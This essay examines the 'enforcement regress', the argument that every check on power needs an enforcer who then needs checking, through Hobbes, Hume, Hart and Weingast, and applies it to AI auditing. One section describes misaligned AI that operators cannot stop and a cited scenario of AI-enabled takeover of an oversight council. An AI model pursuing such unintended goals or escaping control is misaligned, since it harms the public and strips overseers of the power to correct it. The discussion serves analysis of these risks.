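# The enforcement regress: whether accountability over AI ends in command

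## Accountability, command and enforcement

The enforcement regress is an old argument that a limit binds a powerful party only if somebody can enforce it, and that whoever can enforce it then needs limiting too. The argument applies to an accord that six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) reached with the White House on 3 December 2026, in which they agreed to hire outside auditors of model safety by the end of the month (CNA, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord carries no penalties for missing the date. If one of those auditors objects to a model and the company carries on, what happens next depends on whether any person or body can stop the company. It also matters a good deal what else that person or body could do with the same power.

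### Accountability and command

The political scientist Andreas Schedler (1999) divided accountability into two parts. *Accountability & Society* (Ackerman 2004), a paper for a World Bank workshop, quotes his definitions. Answerability is the duty of officials to give information about what they are doing and to explain it. Enforcement is the capacity of the bodies that hold them to account to punish those who have violated their duties. "Sanction" is a clearer word for this capacity, since people also enforce vetoes and court orders that punish nobody. Schedler was willing to speak of accountability even where one of the parts was missing, but others are stricter. *Taking Account of Accountability* (Brinkerhoff 2001), a paper for the US Agency for International Development, described answerability without sanctions as weak accountability.

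The definition of accountability that scholars of public administration cite most often comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough, but for Bovens an actor is only providing information unless a sanction is possible, even if nobody imposes one. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because the effects can be informal. For example, publicity alone ruined the public career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism and corruption.

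Accountability means that one party must answer to another for its conduct and can suffer consequences for it. Command is the power to direct what another party does, at the commander's discretion. A court that fines a transport minister for breaking procurement law holds the minister to account but cannot tell the minister where to build the next road. An army officer who commands a platoon can tell it where to march and change the order an hour later without giving a reason.

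Scholars dispute whether accountability can exist without command. Richard Mulgan, another political scientist, included "superior authority" in his definition of accountability, meaning that those who call for an account claim to stand above those who give it. Ackerman rejected this, arguing that the power to punish differs from rank. In his examples, legislators hold one another to the party platform, colleagues in a ministry hold one another to their duties, and an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against government) can hold an agency to account without outranking it. Bovens drew a related distinction, noting that a court judges officials who are not its agents and to whom it has delegated nothing.

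Ackerman's examples show that accountability can exist without command, but they are weaker evidence that it can exist without command somewhere in the background. His legislators and ministry colleagues discipline one another inside a state that already has courts and police, and the twin brothers he offers as an example of equals presumably have parents with authority over them both. He also conceded that a punishment might be more effective when it comes from a superior.

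Accountability redistributes power. *The Concept(s) of Accountability*, a 2016 article in international legal theory, argues in a note that an account-holder must have some power to be one, so creating a relation of accountability empowers somebody who previously lacked power. The article adds that the new power may be slight. Even then, whoever holds it can misuse it.

### Where checks need an enforcer

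Enforcement means making a decision effective against a party that resists it. The enforcer is whoever controls the force, computing power or money used to do this, which is often not the body that passed judgement. Bovens observed that ombudsmen and many chambers of audit can expose waste and recommend improvements but usually cannot enforce them. They rely on parliament, which can press a minister, who can press the agency heads.

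A veto is a power to block another party's decision. It needs an enforcer only when the other party defies it and can proceed without anything the veto-holder has, such as a signature or a password. If a company's board votes against releasing an AI model and the chief executive releases it anyway, the board has to find employees who will refuse to help, or a judge who will order the release undone and officers who will carry out the order.

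An audit examines somebody's conduct against a standard and ends in a report. The audited party can withhold records or keep the auditor out of the building, and it can also read the findings and change nothing. Brinkerhoff listed national audit institutions among the bodies with a high capacity to enforce, which seems to conflict with Bovens's remark about chambers of audit. Both can be right, because countries give their auditors different powers. Brinkerhoff put ombudsmen, advisory boards and investigative journalists in the low-capacity group, and noted that reporters who expose corruption achieve little unless prosecutors and courts follow it up.

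Contestation is a right to challenge a decision before someone who can change it, such as the right to appeal a refused visa. The challenger may need an enforcer to stop the decision from taking effect during the appeal, since a successful appeal is of little use to someone already deported. The challenger will also need an enforcer if the losing side ignores the ruling.

American financial auditing has all of these parts, joined in a chain. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to police the firms that audit listed companies. The US Department of Justice told the Supreme Court in a brief that the board can investigate an audit firm and suspend its registration, and that the board is itself subject to the "oversight and enforcement authority" of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Under the U.S. Code,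 the SEC may remove or censure a board member who, without reasonable justification, fails to enforce the rules.

People can also contest decisions made along the chain. According to an SEC opinion, the board found that Mark Laccetti, an accountant who had worked with Ernst & Young, had been reckless in conducting an audit. It barred him from registered firms, with leave to reapply after two years, and fined him $85,000. Laccetti appealed to the SEC, challenging the board's procedure and constitutional standing but not its findings about the audit. The SEC reviewed the record afresh and rejected his challenge. In 2018, a federal appeals court set the sanctions aside because the board had refused to let an accounting expert assist him at an interview.

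The same chain shows how close accountability can be to command. Congress had let the SEC remove board members only for listed failures, so members answered to the SEC for those failures and were otherwise free to disagree with it. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, and the SEC has since been able to remove members at will. Members therefore have a reason to do whatever the commissioners want, even when no rule requires it.

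AI auditors have no such settled chain behind them. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about the White House accord, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. It is still the right question, and a full answer would have to include who enforces the second auditors' findings.

### Force, compute and money

Force is the most familiar means of enforcement. If a tenant loses an eviction case and refuses to leave, the judgement has no physical effect on him until bailiffs arrive and remove him.

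Compute means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems. Most companies that use a lot of compute rent at least some of it from a cloud provider. When a customer breaks the terms of service, the provider can suspend the account, which stops the customer's software from running, without having to persuade the customer or find its staff.

Laccetti's $85,000 penalty is an ordinary use of money, but if an offender refuses to pay a fine, a court must be able to order a bank to hand over the sum. Money can also work without a court or anyone else giving an order. Brinkerhoff gives the example of public health clinics that compete for patients on published information about quality. A bad clinic loses patients and the income they bring.

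These means depend on one another. The cloud provider keeps control of its data centre partly because the police would remove an intruder, and the police turn up for work partly because somebody pays them. It is therefore rarely enough to find out who holds one of the three without also asking what would happen if that holder's position came under attack.

Public exposure works through other people, who respond by withdrawing their votes, their custom or their labour, so it is not a separate, fourth means. Brinkerhoff counts it among the "softer" sanctions, and it plainly hurts politicians and companies that depend on their reputations. But it has no effect on a party that can do without all three kinds of support.

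### Why the question matters for AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Much of the worry about such systems concerns the case in which nobody can stop them, because the outcome then depends on their goals. If operators can reliably switch a system off before it does serious damage, they can treat its unintended goals as a fault to repair.

Much the same is true of a person who controls a powerful AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned systems seize power could also let the people who control AI systems do so. Its main reason is that AI could replace human workers. Large undertakings have always needed large numbers of people (130,000 worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million), and whoever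 runs them has to persuade those people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. A small group with a large AI workforce could act without persuading so many people.

The profile includes an invented scenario in which a US government council oversees all American AI development. A company called Apex holds three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. The president proposes to block a merger that would leave one firm with 60% of the compute used to train and run AI in the United States. The council's economic models forecast collapse if he does, and the proposal fails. The council still has all its formal powers, but its members can no longer get an independent view of what they are deciding.

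A story like this is not evidence that the outcome is likely, and 80,000 Hours does not claim that it is certain. Competition might keep capable systems in many hands, and AI might make governments easier to watch. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges in the profile that nobody yet knows which remedies work. One reason it gives for doubt is that people in authority might remove safeguards that others had put in place once they became inconvenient.

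The two dangers call for conflicting remedies. Stopping a misaligned system calls for somebody who can cut off its compute quickly, without a long appeal, even if the company that profits from it objects. But a person or agency with that power could also shut down a rival's systems while sparing a friend's, or make access to AI conditional on political support, and there may be nobody who can stop them.

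### The regress

Every check on a powerful party needs an enforcer. An enforcer strong enough to make the check effective is also a powerful party, so it needs a check too. That check needs its own enforcer, and so on.

The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes concluded that whoever can enforce limits on a ruler is the real ruler, and that limiting power therefore only moves it. Imperial Germany is an example, which *On Accountability and Hierarchy* (Bendor and Swistak 2024) uses for a related purpose. Kaiser Wilhelm II answered to neither parliament nor voters. In 1916 the military sidelined him, and two generals, Hindenburg and Ludendorff, in effect headed the government, also without answering to anyone.

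Bendor and Swistak also put part of the problem into mathematics. They treat an organisation as a set of people joined by arrows, where an arrow from one person to another means that the first reviews the second's performance, and nobody may review themselves. They prove that in any organisation with finitely many members, either some member goes unreviewed or the reviews run in a circle. If we start with any member and trace her reviewer, then that reviewer's reviewer, and so on, we must eventually reach somebody whom nobody reviews or return to somebody we have already passed, because the number of people is finite. Adding an outside agency does not help, because the agency becomes the new top of the chain.

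The difficulty would vanish if there were infinitely many members, since there would always be another superior to appeal to. In monarchies, officials answered to the king and the king answered to God, who, being perfect, needed no reviewer. Bendor and Swistak show that this arrangement is logically consistent for anyone who accepts the premise about God. Without that premise, there must be either an unreviewed party at the top or a circle. They favour the circle, and argue that mass elections create one in which leaders have authority over officials, officials have authority over citizens, and citizens vote on the leaders.

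An arrow in the model stands for a review, and reviews can easily form a circle, as when legislators review judges and judges review legislators. The theorem leaves open whether a reviewer in the circle could enforce an adverse verdict against a member who controlled the army, or the data centres, and chose to ignore it. If one member can safely defy all the others, the circle is in practice a chain with that member at the top.

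Hobbes's conclusion therefore depends on two questions. Does enforcement imply command, so that anyone who can make a decision effective against a powerful party can also direct that party at will? And if a single enforcer would have command, can distributed enforcement, meaning any arrangement in which no party can enforce alone, avoid giving command to anyone?

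## Hobbes's argument that every check needs a stronger enforcer

Hobbes sets out the regress in chapter 29 of *Leviathan* (1651), which lists the diseases that can kill a state. One is the opinion that the sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme power, is subject to the laws. Hobbes argues that putting the laws above the sovereign also puts a judge above him, with "a power to punish him", and so makes a new sovereign. By the same reasoning, the new sovereign would be subject to the laws, so there would have to be "a third to punish the second", and so on "continually without end".

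### The claims behind the passage

The passage relies on several claims that Hobbes defends in other chapters. One is that a ruler cannot bind himself. Hobbes argues in chapter 26 that the sovereign can make and repeal laws, so he can free himself from any law that troubles him, and "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

Hobbes also argues, in chapter 17, that agreements give nobody any security unless some power is strong enough to make people keep them. He applies this to kings in chapter 18, where he calls covenants "but words, and breath" without the public sword. Suppose a king takes the crown on condition that he respects certain liberties, and a subject later accuses him of breaking that condition. If the king denies it, no judge can settle the matter, and the two sides return to fighting.

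Hobbes's most important claim here, in chapter 20, is that anyone who thinks the sovereign's power too great and wants to reduce it must submit to whatever power can limit it, "that is to say, to a greater". He accepts that some kings have limited power, but argues in chapter 19 that a king whom others can limit is not sovereign. The kings of ancient Sparta had the privilege of leading the army, for example, but Hobbes holds that the sovereign was the ephors, a board of magistrates.

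### Deciding and enforcing

The philosopher Jean Hampton turned all this into numbered steps. Her version, which comes from *Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Hampton 1995), runs roughly as follows:

1. A political institution exists only if it can resolve or forestall every conflict among the people who interact in a territory.
2. An institution whose highest authority is a set of rules cannot do this. People will disagree about what the rules mean and when they apply, and even a clear rule will provoke argument from those who stand to lose by it.
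3. An institution can resolve every conflict only if it gives total power to a human will, which may be the will of one person, a group or everybody.
4. Therefore only institutions that give total power to a human will are political institutions.

This is mostly an argument about who decides. But Hampton thinks that Hobbes stated the regress best in an earlier book, *De Cive*, and the passage she quotes from it is about who is stronger. Hobbes writes there that whoever sets limits "must have a greater power than he who is confined by them". His argument in *De Cive* has different steps:

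1. A limit on someone's power must come from somebody with greater power.
2. That second party's power is either unlimited or limited by somebody with greater power still.
3. The series must stop, because no force within the state exceeds that of all its citizens together.
4. Therefore every state contains some person or body whose power has no limit except the strength of the state itself.

Whoever can make a ruling that nobody can appeal has final authority to decide, though someone else often has the power to enforce the ruling. The US Supreme Court makes the final ruling in lawsuits about the Constitution, but it commands no soldiers, and the marshals who carry out federal court orders work for the Department of Justice.

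Hobbes shifts between the right to decide and the power to enforce without saying so. In the passage about limited kings, he begins with those who "have the power to limit" the king and ends with the assembly which "had the right to limit him". But an assembly could have the right without the soldiers to enforce it, or the reverse. In chapter 29 he joins the judge and the power to punish with an "and", as if they had to come together.

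Hobbes treats these powers together because they depend on one another. In chapter 18 he argues that a sovereign who gives away the militia keeps the courts "in vain", because nobody will execute the laws. He holds that command of the militia is enough to make someone sovereign, but he also writes that the militia is in vain without the power of raising money. These two claims do not fit together well. If an army is useless without pay, a general who depends on somebody else for money is not supreme, because that person has some hold over him. Hobbes concludes that one sovereign must have all of these powers, but an opponent could accept everything he observes and conclude that they should be in different hands.

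The distinction also matters in a more recent dispute about democracy. Followers of Hobbes such as Richard Tuck separate sovereignty from government. They consider a state democratic if the people ultimately have absolute sovereignty, even if this sovereignty is usually "sleeping" and the people exercise it only in a mass vote that calls the government to account. Field (2020), in *A Puzzle for Hobbes's Conception of Political Unity*, criticises this separation both as a reading of Hobbes and as an idea. One difficulty is that a sleeping people has final authority but no force of its own. If it votes a government out and the government refuses to leave, the result depends on what soldiers and officials do.

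### The ruler at the end of the chain

If Hobbes is right, every state has somebody at the top who answers to no one, and he accepted this. He conceded in chapter 18 that subjects may well suffer under unlimited power, but he argued that the worst they are likely to suffer is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. He also thought that rulers have little to gain from weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength lies in the vigour of his people.

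Immanuel Kant took the regress further. In the sixth proposition of his *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), he argued that human beings living together need a master because each wants laws that restrain everyone but is tempted to exempt himself. Any master, whether one person or a chosen group, is also human, and so faces the same temptation and needs a master too. Kant thought this was the hardest problem facing humanity and that people could approach a perfect solution but never reach one.

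Hobbes wants the chain of judges to end so that disputes will end, and any sufficiently strong ruler can do that. Kant worries that people abuse power when nobody can restrain them, and finding the strongest person in the country does nothing to solve that problem and may make it worse. Kant writes as though the restraint had to come from above, but his reasons support a weaker claim. If a ruler would behave better because somebody could force him to obey the law, that somebody could in principle be an equal, or several equals acting together.

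### Chains and loops

Hobbes writes of a chain of judges "without end", but a state has a finite number of people. Bendor and Swistak's proof about reviewers therefore applies to enforcers too, and if no one is at the top, the chain must loop back on itself.

Hobbes assumes that an enforcer must be strictly more powerful than whoever it restrains, which rules out loops. If B is more powerful than A, and C is more powerful than B, then C is more powerful than A, so A cannot restrain C. Power in this sense is like height. Five people cannot stand in a ring with each taller than the person on the left, and any finite group has somebody whom nobody else exceeds.

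Even on this assumption, Hobbes has shown only that there is at least one such person. Two lords could have armies of equal size, and neither could limit the other, so the country would have two unlimited powers. To reach a single sovereign, Hobbes also has to claim that equals who share a territory will fight until one of them wins. This may be true, but it is a claim about how people behave and does not follow from the regress.

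The assumption also leaves out combined force. Suppose that three barons have one unit of force each and that the larger force always wins. Any two barons can together overcome the third, so the other two can punish any baron who breaks a rule, and no baron is supreme.

When baron A breaks a rule, B and C restrain him, and when B breaks one, A and C do. Hobbes was right that a greater power does the limiting, since two of three equally powerful barons are stronger than the third. But he wrongly treated that greater power as a single fixed party that needs a superior of its own.

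The barons do not have to be equal. All that the example requires is that no baron has as much force as the other two combined. With forces a, b and c, this means that

a < b + c, b < a + c and c < a + b.

Forces of 3, 4 and 5 satisfy these conditions. Forces of 2, 3 and 6 do not, because the strongest baron can defeat the other two together, so they cannot check him. The example also depends on two assumptions that could fail: that two barons will act when the third breaks a rule, and that they will not use their joint strength to rule him.

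Hobbes could reply that the three barons form a sovereign assembly. His theory allows this, since he counts rule by an assembly of some of the people as an aristocracy. But the conclusion is then much less alarming than it first appeared, because each member still answers to the others even though the assembly as a whole answers to nobody.

Hobbes tells a story about Athens to show the damage that even a small limit on power can do. The Athenians had made it a capital offence to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis. Solon wanted to propose exactly that, so he had people spread word that he was mad, then dressed and acted like a madman and made his proposal in verse. The Athenians had bound only themselves, which Hobbes thought was no bond at all, yet Solon still thought it necessary to pretend to be insane. Although the assembly could not punish itself, it could punish any member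 who spoke, and it could not consider a proposal that nobody dared to make.

### Whether a balance can last

Hobbes's best answer to the three barons is that they will not stay balanced for long. In chapter 17, he observes that when numbers are small, a small addition to one side is enough to decide a war, which encourages people to start one. This is true of two equal barons. With three, one baron would have to double his strength to match the other two, so the arrangement can survive some growth. It is more fragile when barons change sides. If they have forces of 5, 5 and 1, any two can still defeat the third, but the weakest baron decides which of the strong ones wins, so both have reason to bribe or threaten him.

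Hobbes also argues that large numbers do not solve the problem. People who each follow their own judgement disagree about how best to use their strength and hinder one another, so a much smaller group that agrees can defeat them.

In chapter 29, Hobbes also cites the Roman republic, where neither the senate nor the people claimed the whole power. He writes that this led first to the seditions of the Gracchi and Saturninus, then to the wars of Marius and Sulla, and finally to the war between Pompey and Caesar, which ended in monarchy. In his English examples, the Pope supported Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French supported the barons who rebelled against King John. So if a king gives up some power, hoping to take it back later, a neighbouring state may help his subjects keep it.

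Hobbes blamed the civil war of his time on the same error. He argues in chapter 18 that the people would never have divided into armies if most of England had not believed that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared power. In chapter 29 he describes a government in which an assembly controls the money, one man commands the forces, and laws need the consent of both and of a third party. He calls this "three independent factions" and compares it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side, though he says the comparison would need one more man on the other side. He thinks such a government sometimes fails to agree on good laws, but more often the assembly will not supply the money.

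These examples show that divided governments can collapse, and Hobbes had lived through one such collapse, but they are weaker evidence that division was the cause. By the traditional dates, the Roman republic lasted more than 370 years before Tiberius Gracchus became tribune. The emperors who replaced it also fought civil wars, including one in AD 69 that put four men on the throne within about a year. When critics objected that no people had ever acknowledged the kind of sovereign he described, Hobbes replied in chapter 20 that practice proves nothing, since even if everyone in the world built houses on sand, it would not follow that they ought to. By the same reasoning, the examples of Rome and England can do little to establish his theory.

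Hobbes also admits that a balance of power can hold. In chapter 25 he lists "the mutual fear of equal factions" among the things that have kept great popular commonwealths going. He would probably not have called the result peace, since in chapter 18 he describes people who are ready to take up arms for their opinions as living in "only a Cessation of Armes for feare of one another".

*Hobbes on the International Rule of Law* (2014) quotes Hobbes's remark that kings, having no superior, are "in continuall jealousies" and stand like gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. In Hobbes's terms this is a state of war, but he adds that it does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government, because the kings protect the industry of their subjects. On his own account, then, armed parties with nobody above them can coexist for long periods in tolerable conditions,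 at least when they are states.

### Rules that settle who decides

Another reply to Hobbes does not depend on equal forces. S. A. Lloyd's *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government*, a chapter in Finkelstein and Skerker's *Sovereignty and the New Executive Authority* (2018), argues that a complex system such as the United States government may escape Hobbes's dilemma if it is "determinately rule-governed". On a natural reading, this means that the rules give one body the final decision on each question, though not necessarily the same body on every question. For instance, an American president can veto a bill, but the bill still becomes law if two-thirds of each house of Congress then vote for it. This ends the dispute without anyone having to establish whether the president or Congress is supreme.

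Hobbes would ask who decides what the rules mean. Advocates of divided power in seventeenth-century England had already faced this question. Hampton discusses a pamphlet by Philip Hunton, who thought Parliament should limit the king but knew royalists believed this would lead to anarchy. If the king and Parliament disagree about where the king's powers end, either one of them has the last word, and so seems to be sovereign after all, or neither does.

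If a court had the last word on such questions, Hobbes would say that the court is sovereign. But a court that decides which body may raise taxes does not get to set the taxes itself, and it has no army to take over the job. This reply works only because deciding and enforcing are separate, a distinction Hobbes tends to blur. Hampton goes further and argues that Hobbes was wrong to think only a human will can govern. She holds that law can be the ultimate governor in a political society, and that Hobbes's own method of founding the state on a contract implies this.

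Rotation in office is another possible way out of the regress. *Norberto Bobbio*, an article about the Italian political philosopher, describes a similar problem that it calls the "Hobbes challenge". If politics is impossible without law, and all law comes from politics, there seems to be either a vicious circle or an infinite regress. The article's answer is a republic of political equals in which people rule and are ruled in turn, so those who enforce the law one year are subject to it under somebody else the next. But this works only if those in office leave when their turn is over, and somebody may have to enforce the rule that requires them to leave.

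Lloyd notes that the power to enforce must follow the authority to decide. If the rules let Congress decide a tax, officials have to collect the tax Congress chose, even if the president would have preferred another. If the rules give the president a military decision, soldiers have to obey the president. The rules cannot force anyone to do this, so a divided government depends on large numbers of soldiers and officials accepting the rules about whose orders count.

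Hobbes's sovereign depends on acceptance too, because no ruler can personally overpower a nation. *The Representation of Hobbesian Sovereignty* (2013) points out that Hobbes recognised coercion alone could never keep order and wanted the state to shape public opinion. His case against divided government must then be that people agree more readily on a person than on a set of rules. That is sometimes true, especially in a war, but it is least true when a king dies. In chapter 19, Hobbes concedes that the right of succession is most difficult in a monarchy, and that working out who the heir is can take "a more exact ratiocination than every man is accustomed to use". If the king left no clear instructions, his subjects must look to custom or, if there is none, to presumptions about which relative he would have preferred. These are rules that people can dispute, and only the dead king had the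 authority to interpret them.

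## Why the people who enforce commands obey

A king who orders an arrest usually sends an officer to make it. If the officer refuses, the king can send another to punish him, but the second may refuse too. Hobbes argued that every limit on a ruler needs an enforcer stronger than the ruler. The same problem applies to a ruler's own orders, since no king can coerce his whole army by himself.

Soldiers must therefore obey for some reason other than the ruler's personal strength. Whatever that reason is, it might also lead them to side with a court against the ruler. If so, accountability would be no harder to explain than command.

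### Hobbes on the loyalty of the army

Hobbes raised the problem himself in *Behemoth*, a dialogue about the causes of the English civil war that he wrote in the late 1660s. One speaker wants the king to have enough money to raise an army that could suppress any rebellion. The other replies that an army is not enough if people do not know their duty, and asks "what shall force the army?" He mentions the trained bands (England's part-time militia) and the janissaries (the Ottoman infantry who had killed Sultan Osman II in 1622).

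The dialogue also describes how Charles I lost his forces. He had a right to the navy, the stores of ammunition and the trained soldiers, but Hobbes thought this right "signifies little" once their custodians became the king's enemies. Hobbes blamed Presbyterian preachers and seditious politicians for turning them. Elsewhere in the dialogue he writes that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people".

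In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that punishment cannot replace belief. No civil law or "terrour of legal punishment" can maintain the sovereign's rights, he writes, because a law against rebellion binds only people who already think they ought to keep their agreements. Everyone else sees punishment as an act of hostility and will fight back as soon as they think they are strong enough. The threat of hanging may stop a single deserter, but a regiment that has turned against the king will fight anyone sent to punish it.

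Hobbes's remedy is public instruction. He wanted people to assemble on regular days, as the Jews did on the Sabbath, to hear what their duties were and who held sovereign power. He thought the minds of common people were "like clean paper" unless powerful men or scholars had already written on them. Preachers trained at the universities would do the teaching. But Hobbes complained that the universities had long upheld the Pope's power against the state, and a sovereign can dismiss disloyal professors only if officials carry out the dismissals. So instruction may strengthen obedience, but the sovereign already needs some obedience to control what is taught.

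Field (2014) argues in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* that Hobbes changed his mind about what a sovereign's power is. In his early books, subjects create a state by agreeing to obey, and the sovereign's power is the sum of theirs, so the right to be obeyed is much the same thing as the ability to secure obedience. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes begins to separate the two. On Field's reading, a sovereign can have full authority while his effective power varies, sometimes severely, so he has to keep working to secure it.

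The regress argument needs someone with more power than everyone he restrains. It is weaker if power depends on who is currently obeying, because power can then pass from one person to another in an afternoon without anyone gaining a weapon.

### Hume on opinion and fear

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so the few who govern have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of military despotisms. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

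Hume listed three opinions that support a government: that it is useful to the people it governs, that its rulers have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. He accepted that people also obey out of fear or in hope of reward, but argued that these motives work only when a ruler already has some authority. A tyrant's own strength does not reach far, so people who fear him mostly fear what others will do on his behalf.

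Hume wrote that a tyrant's power beyond his own strength must rest on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". Suppose a hundred guards all hate the tyrant, but each believes the other ninety-nine are loyal. Each guard obeys because he fears the rest. The tyrant is secure even though nobody supports him, but he would lose power if all the guards learned the truth at the same moment.

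Hume also thought that strength was of limited use without a recognised claim to power. He argued that a class of people may own much of a country's property for centuries without governing it if the original constitution gave them no share of power. None of them would have a pretext for taking office, and the public would not support a usurper. If the constitution gave them even a small share, they could gradually expand it, as the House of Commons had done in England. So rules about who may do what can help determine who becomes powerful, whereas Hobbes tends to treat rules as the product of power someone already has.

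But a ruler's dependence on opinion does not protect everyone. The emperor had to persuade his guards, but he could ignore the opinions of the subjects they controlled. Hume says that a government is secure if the right opinion prevails among the public or just "among those who have the force in their hands". A few thousand well-paid soldiers can sometimes hold down millions of people, and a ruler who could replace soldiers with machines might need to persuade even fewer people.

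### Where legal sanctions run out

The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen discussed a legal version of the problem in his *General Theory of Law and State* (1945). He held that a legal norm requires officials to apply a sanction when somebody behaves in a certain way. If an official fails to apply it, another norm could provide a sanction for the official, and a third norm could provide one for whoever fails to punish that official. But a legal system has a finite number of norms, so some sanction must have no further sanction to enforce it.

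Kelsen accepted this and denied that it damaged his theory. In his view, a norm is a law because it prescribes a sanction, whether or not a second sanction guarantees that officials will apply the first. This preserves his definition of law but does not explain why the last official in the series does his job.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a fuller explanation in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued against the view that law consists of commands from a sovereign whom people habitually obey and who obeys nobody else. One of his objections was that when a king dies, his heir's first order can be law immediately, although nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying the heir. People must already accept a rule about who makes law, and that rule cannot get its authority from the commands of a king who is dead.

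Hart replaced the sovereign with a "rule of recognition", which officials use to identify all the other rules of their legal system. In Britain, judges treat whatever Parliament enacts as law. Dyzenhaus (1993), in *Law and Public Reason*, explains that for Hart we discover this rule by watching which arguments officials accept as proof that something is law and how they criticise colleagues who depart from the practice. The rule exists because officials follow it and the rest of the population generally acquiesces. The series ends in a practice shared by many people, none of whom has to be above the others. The practice also includes a mild form of accountability, because a judge who ignores a valid statute can expect other judges to object.

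Dyzenhaus complains that Hart never explains why officials accept the rule of recognition. Hart regarded this as a question from outside the legal system, though he later admitted that his theory did not explain why judges accept the rule. The obvious candidate was a moral reason, which he most wanted to avoid. Dyzenhaus thinks Hobbes at least has an answer, which is that officials should obey whoever has effective power because the alternative is civil war.

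The regress ends when officials accept the rule, whether out of conviction, out of habit or for a salary. Their reasons matter more when somebody attacks the practice, as in a South African case from the 1950s that Dyzenhaus describes. The Nationalist government wanted to remove voters of mixed race from the common electoral roll, which required a two-thirds majority of both houses of Parliament sitting together. It lacked that majority, so it passed the law by simple majorities, and the country's highest court struck the law down. Parliament then made itself the final court of appeal on constitutional questions, and the judges struck that down too. The government then added enough senators to reach two-thirds and enlarged the court from six judges to eleven. The enlarged court upheld the law that had added the senators, with one judge dissenting.

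Hart wrote of such conflicts that "all that succeeds is success". Dyzenhaus argues that Hobbes would have gone further and told the judges to give way at the start, because the government had effective power. But the government had the police and the army when it lost the first two cases, and it did not use them to impose the law. Instead, it spent about five years looking for a method that a court would accept. This suggests that its power depended partly on officials and voters who still expected it to obey judges. Their expectations affected how the government got its way but did not stop it, and an almost entirely white electorate had re-elected it with a larger majority in 1953.

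Hampton, who had set out Hobbes's regress, gave the general population a larger part than Hart did. In her later work, including *Political Philosophy* (1997), she treated political authority as a convention about who should rule and by what rules. The governed sustain this convention by taking part in it and can change or end it by withdrawing their support. On this view, people lend power to their rulers, whereas Hobbes thought they had to surrender it for good. Elections let people take that power back by an agreed procedure, without a rebellion.

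But a regime can depend on the governed without being accountable to them. Dyzenhaus points out that the South African legal system survived even though its laws oppressed most of its subjects, because the state could effectively coerce them. One person who withdraws support from such a regime may go to prison without weakening it. The governed can use the power Hampton describes only if enough of them withdraw support at about the same time.

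### A game between a ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled this problem as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler decides whether to violate the citizens' rights, and each group then decides whether to resist. The ruler can survive resistance from one group but not from both, so he does best if he can abuse one while the other does nothing.

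The following numbers are illustrative and not Weingast's. Each group starts with 10 units of wealth, and the ruler has an income of 2. He can seize 4 units from group A. Resisting costs a group 1 unit, whether or not it succeeds. If both groups resist, the ruler loses everything and A recovers its property.

| Who resists the seizure | Ruler | Group A | Group B, if it considers only today | Group B, if it expects to lose 2 later |
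|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| A alone | 6 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| B alone | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Both | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If B considers only today, it stays out of the fight, because whatever A does, B keeps 10 by doing nothing and 9 by resisting. A knows this and gives in, because it keeps 6 by giving in and would keep only 5 by fighting alone. The ruler takes the money and survives. A could promise to reward B for its help, but then somebody would have to enforce the promise.

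Now suppose B thinks that if the ruler succeeds in this, A will not help B in future, and there is an even chance that the ruler will seize 4 from B as well. B then has an expected future loss of 2 unless both groups resist now. There are two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. In one, neither group resists because each expects the other to do nothing, so the ruler seizes the property. In the other, each group would resist because it expects the other to, so the ruler does not seize the property because he would lose his income of 2.

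The two equilibria involve the same people, weapons and wealth, but differ in what the groups expect of each other. In one the ruler can take what he likes, and in the other he obeys a limit, although there is no stronger party to make him. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing because respecting it is in the ruler's own interest.

A publicly known rule can help the groups reach the better equilibrium. Suppose the ruler describes the seizure as a tax. A thinks it is theft, while B is unsure whether it is lawful and does not know how many others object. If everybody knows that the ruler may not tax without a vote of Parliament, and no vote was held, both groups can recognise the breach and expect each other to do so. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), which discusses Weingast's later work on constitutions, distinguishes this kind of coordination from contestation.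 People who contest a decision work within the legal order, while people who coordinate against a ruler signal that the order may no longer bind them.

Weingast applied his framework to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s, Charles II drove many Whigs, who wanted to limit the crown's power, out of local government. The Tories, who supported the crown, went along with it. His successor, James II, then began to remove Tories too. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to intervene, and some of James's senior officers deserted to William. James fled, and the following year the Declaration of Rights listed things that a king could not lawfully do.

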